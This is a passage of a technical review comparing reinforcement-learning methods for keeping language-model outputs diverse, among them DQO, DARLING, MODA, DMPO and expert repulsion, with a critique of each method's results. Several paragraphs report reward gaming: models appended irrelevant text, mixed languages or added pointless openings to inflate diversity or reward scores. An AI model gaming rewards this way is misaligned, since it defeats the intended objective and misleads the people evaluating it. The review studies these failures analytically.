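The model draws each answer in a group independently, so the second answer cannot depend on the first, but the paper's formula for the optimal policy assumes the model can choose the whole group jointly. Even a model that spreads its probability evenly over four modes covers all four in only 9% of groups of four. The bonus can make repeats rarer, but it cannot produce the coordinated groups in the formula.

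On grade-school mathematics, DQO raised pass@10 from GRPO's 87.9% to 91.2%, while pass@1 barely changed (76.8% and 76.3%). A simple entropy bonus did slightly better on both measures, with a pass@10 of 92.6% and a pass@1 of 77.0%. DQO did better than the entropy bonus on general instructions, where it raised the average reward from 5.65 to 5.92, while the entropy bonus lowered it to 4.71.

The same experiments show that surface variety can be misleading. A method that rewards unlikely answers raised the share of distinct four-word sequences on the mathematics problems from 0.32 to 0.86, far above DQO's 0.42, but its pass@10 was 80.4%, lower than plain GRPO's.

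DQO also needs a suitable quality reward. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant text, which moved the embeddings apart without lowering the correctness reward. They therefore used a learned reward model that scores the whole response, even for mathematics. They acknowledge that this limits DQO's use in reasoning tasks and that DQO's results depend on the quality of the embeddings.

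### Rewarding answers from different clusters

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces distances with a classifier that predicts whether two answers mean the same thing. Its method, DARLING, clusters equivalent answers and multiplies each answer's reward by the fraction of the other answers outside its cluster. If two of four jokes make the same pun and the other two are distinct, the rewards for the matching jokes are multiplied by two thirds and the other rewards are unchanged.

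An answer in a cluster with probability m therefore earns r(1 − m) on average. Without a KL term, the clusters' probabilities stop changing when every surviving cluster earns the same average. Two clusters with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 settle at 53% and 47%, the same as under inverse probability scaling. Lower-reward clusters are less protected when there are more clusters. If nine clusters have a reward of 1, a tenth disappears unless its reward is above 0.89, which is the average the other nine earn when each has a probability of 11%.

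Multiplying the reward by a diversity term removes the need to choose a weight for a diversity bonus, but it makes the result depend on the reward's zero point. Adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score leaves preferences unchanged but changes how much an answer gains from being distinct. If the scores were negative, multiplying them by the larger share that distinct answers receive would penalise those answers.

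Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts, with groups of eight answers. The table shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat quality test judged by GPT-4o, and the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Training | 8B: win rate | 8B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
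| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

On the smaller model, DARLING more than doubled GRPO's NoveltyBench count and won more comparisons, so the added variety didn't lower quality. It also had higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO on competition mathematics. The NoveltyBench count is not fully independent evidence, though, because the training classifier and the benchmark's classifier learned from the same human labels. A model that exploits a weakness in one may also exploit it in the other.

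In one example, a user asked for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet, and the original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, with a different explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct, but the four answers give a shopper only three suggestions. Each new answer also included a paragraph of reasoning, which the user had asked not to hear.

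### Giving each answer a role

MODA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), gets round the limit on independent draws. During training, the system prompt tells the model "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on up to six, and each role answers the same question. The reward is

quality + λ × g × (distance to the nearest other answer) − penalties,

where λ is the weight of the diversity bonus. The gate g is 1 if a reward model scores the answer above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the threshold comes from five answers by the original model to the same prompt. The penalties discourage excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting.

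Because the roles have different prompts, the model can learn to assign each role its own mode, and six answers can then cover six modes every time. Nothing rewards variety within a role, so the model could always give the same answer for a given role. A user who omits the role gets the model's standard behaviour. The diversity tests used role prompts, so they don't show whether ordinary sampling became more varied.

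The clearest evidence of new modes comes from a test that asked for a shade of blue. The trained model named 40 different shades in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Role prompts explain only part of MODA's gains, since the trained model's mean embedding distance was 77% higher than the untrained model's with the same prompts.

The next table covers three benchmarks: NoveltyBench, HypoBench (proposing hypotheses from data) and PreScience (proposing future papers). Each cell gives the value before and after training, and each benchmark has its own quality scale. The discriminator is a separate network that predicts whether two answers differ in meaning.

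| Benchmark | Reasoning before answering | Embedding distance | Discriminator | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | Off | 0.224 → 0.470 | 0.493 → 0.537 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench | Off | 0.144 → 0.547 | 0.384 → 0.480 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience | Off | 0.155 → 0.176 | 0.431 → 0.440 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| NoveltyBench | On | 0.258 → 0.800 | 0.510 → 0.589 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench | On | 0.164 → 0.875 | 0.399 → 0.579 | 3.93 → 3.71 |

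Only the first row shows a clear gain in both variety and quality. The embedding distance rises much more than the discriminator score, as expected when training rewards embedding distance directly. The two measures use different scales, so the gap doesn't prove that the extra variety is superficial.

With reasoning on, the distances are suspiciously large. On a further set of open-ended prompts, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt fell to about 0.09, below the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang, Chai and colleagues found for unrelated prompts using a different embedding model. For this set, *Forty Shades of Blue* measures quality by accuracy on general benchmarks, without role prompts, and reports no quality score for the varied answers. Its claim to beat every baseline on both quality and diversity therefore combines results from two different ways of using the model.

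The paper tests how easily the reward can fail. Training with only the diversity term gave the highest diversity, but accuracy with role prompts collapsed. When a weighted sum replaced the gate, a low weight increased diversity slightly, while high weights increased it a lot but reduced accuracy with role prompts. Without the language penalty, the model sometimes mixed languages, which increased its measured diversity.

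The gate blocks only the tricks that the reward model penalises. After training with MODA, another model, GLM-4-9B, began adding pointless openings such as "As a model" to its answers. The paper attributes this to a reward model that favours long responses. Removing the openings raised the NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 measured before training.

### Rehearsing the reference model's answers

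Some methods leave out answer similarity and change the divergence instead. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, first let the reference model attempt each training problem eight times. For their Llama model, problems with at least six correct attempts go into a "mastered" set and the rest into a "hard" set. Training then minimises

(reward loss on hard problems) + η × D(q, p_ref) on mastered problems,

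where D is the forward KL or another divergence and η is its weight.

With the forward KL, the second term trains the model to imitate stored correct answers from the reference model. The problems with stored answers have no reward term, so the optimum on them is the distribution of those answers. GX-Chen and colleagues analysed a different method, which adds a forward KL penalty to the reward on every problem. Hard problems have no KL term here, so diversity on them can be protected only through the shared weights.

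The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries on the Bird benchmark. Spider is another query benchmark. The last column averages pass@k, with k from 8 to 64, over six mathematics benchmarks. "Single" is accuracy when the model picks the most likely token at each step. The α-divergence ranges from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

| Training | Bird: single | Bird: pass@16 | Spider: single | Spider: pass@16 | Mathematics |
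|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL term | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL on all problems | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.2, mastered problems | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Forward KL, mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, mastered problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

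Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that reverse KL is a primary cause of collapse. But the data is also handled differently in their reverse-KL run, so the comparison changes both the divergence and the data. The run at α = 0.2 helps separate the two effects because it uses the split data with a divergence close to reverse KL. In mathematics, this run achieves three quarters of the improvement from reverse KL to forward KL, so most of that improvement probably comes from the split and the stored answers. On Spider, it does no better than reverse KL on pass@16, and the improvement appears only as the divergence approaches forward KL.

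On Bird, forward and reverse KL give nearly the same pass@16. None of the trained models in the table matches the original model's pass@16 on either query benchmark. Applying both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every problem raised pass@16 to 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, but gave lower single-answer accuracy than GRPO.

In a smaller experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues counted modes directly. They built a model that wrote queries in five styles, trained it further, then sampled 32 answers per question. With reverse KL, most answers used a single style, while forward KL preserved several. The researchers identified each style by its opening words, so the test doesn't show whether the queries themselves differed.

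If all five styles earn the same reward, the optimum under reverse KL keeps the reference model's odds between them, so it cannot explain this collapse. The source of the samples explains it better. Reverse KL is estimated from the model's own answers, so it cannot restore a style that has vanished from them, whereas training on stored reference answers keeps raising that style's probability.

### Matching probabilities within a group

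Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, propose a method called DMPO, which needs no stored answers. For a group of sampled answers, it defines the target share of answer i as

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α).

It then computes the model's own share qᵢ from each answer's average log-probability per token and adds the mean of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² to the GRPO loss. At the chosen α = 1/15, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers gives target shares of 82% and 18%.

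Li, Li and colleagues present this as an approximation to forward KL, which they credit with covering modes. But forward KL protects modes because its penalty grows without limit as the model's share of a good answer goes to zero. The squared error does not grow this way, and they chose it for that reason, to keep the gradients stable. The target also includes only answers already in the group, so it cannot recover a mode that the model no longer samples.

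Averaging over tokens causes another mismatch, between an answer's share and how often the model produces it. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 200-token answer and a 400-token answer have equal shares, but the model produces the shorter one more than a billion times as often. Matching these shares therefore doesn't make the model sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α), although the paper claims it does.

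The main test used ten optimisation problems presented as pictures, such as finding a short tour of several cities. Quality is a solution's value relative to a standard algorithm's, with invalid solutions scoring zero. DMPO's average quality was 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, and 61.9% of its answers were valid, compared with 55.7%. On six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

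These gains come from single answers, so they don't measure variety. As evidence of variety, Li, Li and colleagues report that the best of 16 solutions reached a quality of 58.3% with DMPO and 51.9% with GRPO. They argue that a collapsed model would stop improving with more samples. But GRPO's chance of finding a valid solution rose from 54.7% with one sample to 96.0% with sixteen, so it can't always have repeated the same answer. DMPO produced the better set of solutions, but the researchers didn't count how many were different.

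Token entropy was lower with DMPO than with GRPO. Li, Li and colleagues interpret this as confident reasoning with varied strategies, but it could equally mean that the model became more accurate and less varied. When the Jensen–Shannon divergence replaced squared error, quality was only 38.6%, almost the same as with GRPO. The choice of loss therefore affects quality, but these results don't show that mode coverage is the reason.

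### Repulsion between experts

Dia (2026), in *Variational Proximal Policy Optimization*, applies SVGD inside a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 20 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Dia treats every expert as a particle. Experts that often work on the same tokens share gradients, while those that rarely do are meant to repel each other.

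Two experts can be far apart in parameter space and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, together with their connections, changes its weight vector but none of its outputs. Dia avoids part of this problem by comparing the main direction of each expert's output instead of its weights, but later layers can still turn different directions into the same words.

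Each token passes through several experts, and the model samples its text from their combined output. If the router always sends a prompt to the same experts, making the other experts different has little effect on the answers. MODA avoids this problem because its repulsion acts on finished answers rather than on parameters.

The printed equations raise two further doubts. In SVGD, the repulsive term uses the kernel's slope with respect to the other particle. Dia's update uses the slope with respect to the expert being updated but keeps the plus sign, which would make the experts more alike. The kernel also depends on an arbitrary sign, because the main direction of a matrix can point either way, so two identical experts could have a cosine similarity of 1 or −1 depending on their random starting vectors. The code may handle both points correctly. A separate loss discourages overlap between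 experts that process the same token.

Dia compared the method with GRPO on a model with 33 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active per token. With responses of up to 16,000 tokens, the model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1487 to 1666, and pass@1 rose from 26.6% to 30.2%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the two methods performed equally well. Dia suggests that longer responses let repulsion push the experts towards different solution strategies.

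The paper doesn't measure whether the strategies differed. It reports no output diversity and no pass@k for k above 1, and Dia acknowledges having no measurements of how the router used the experts or how much the experts overlapped. The gains could have come from the Stein update, the loss that penalizes overlap, or the new limits on step size, because the results don't separate their effects.
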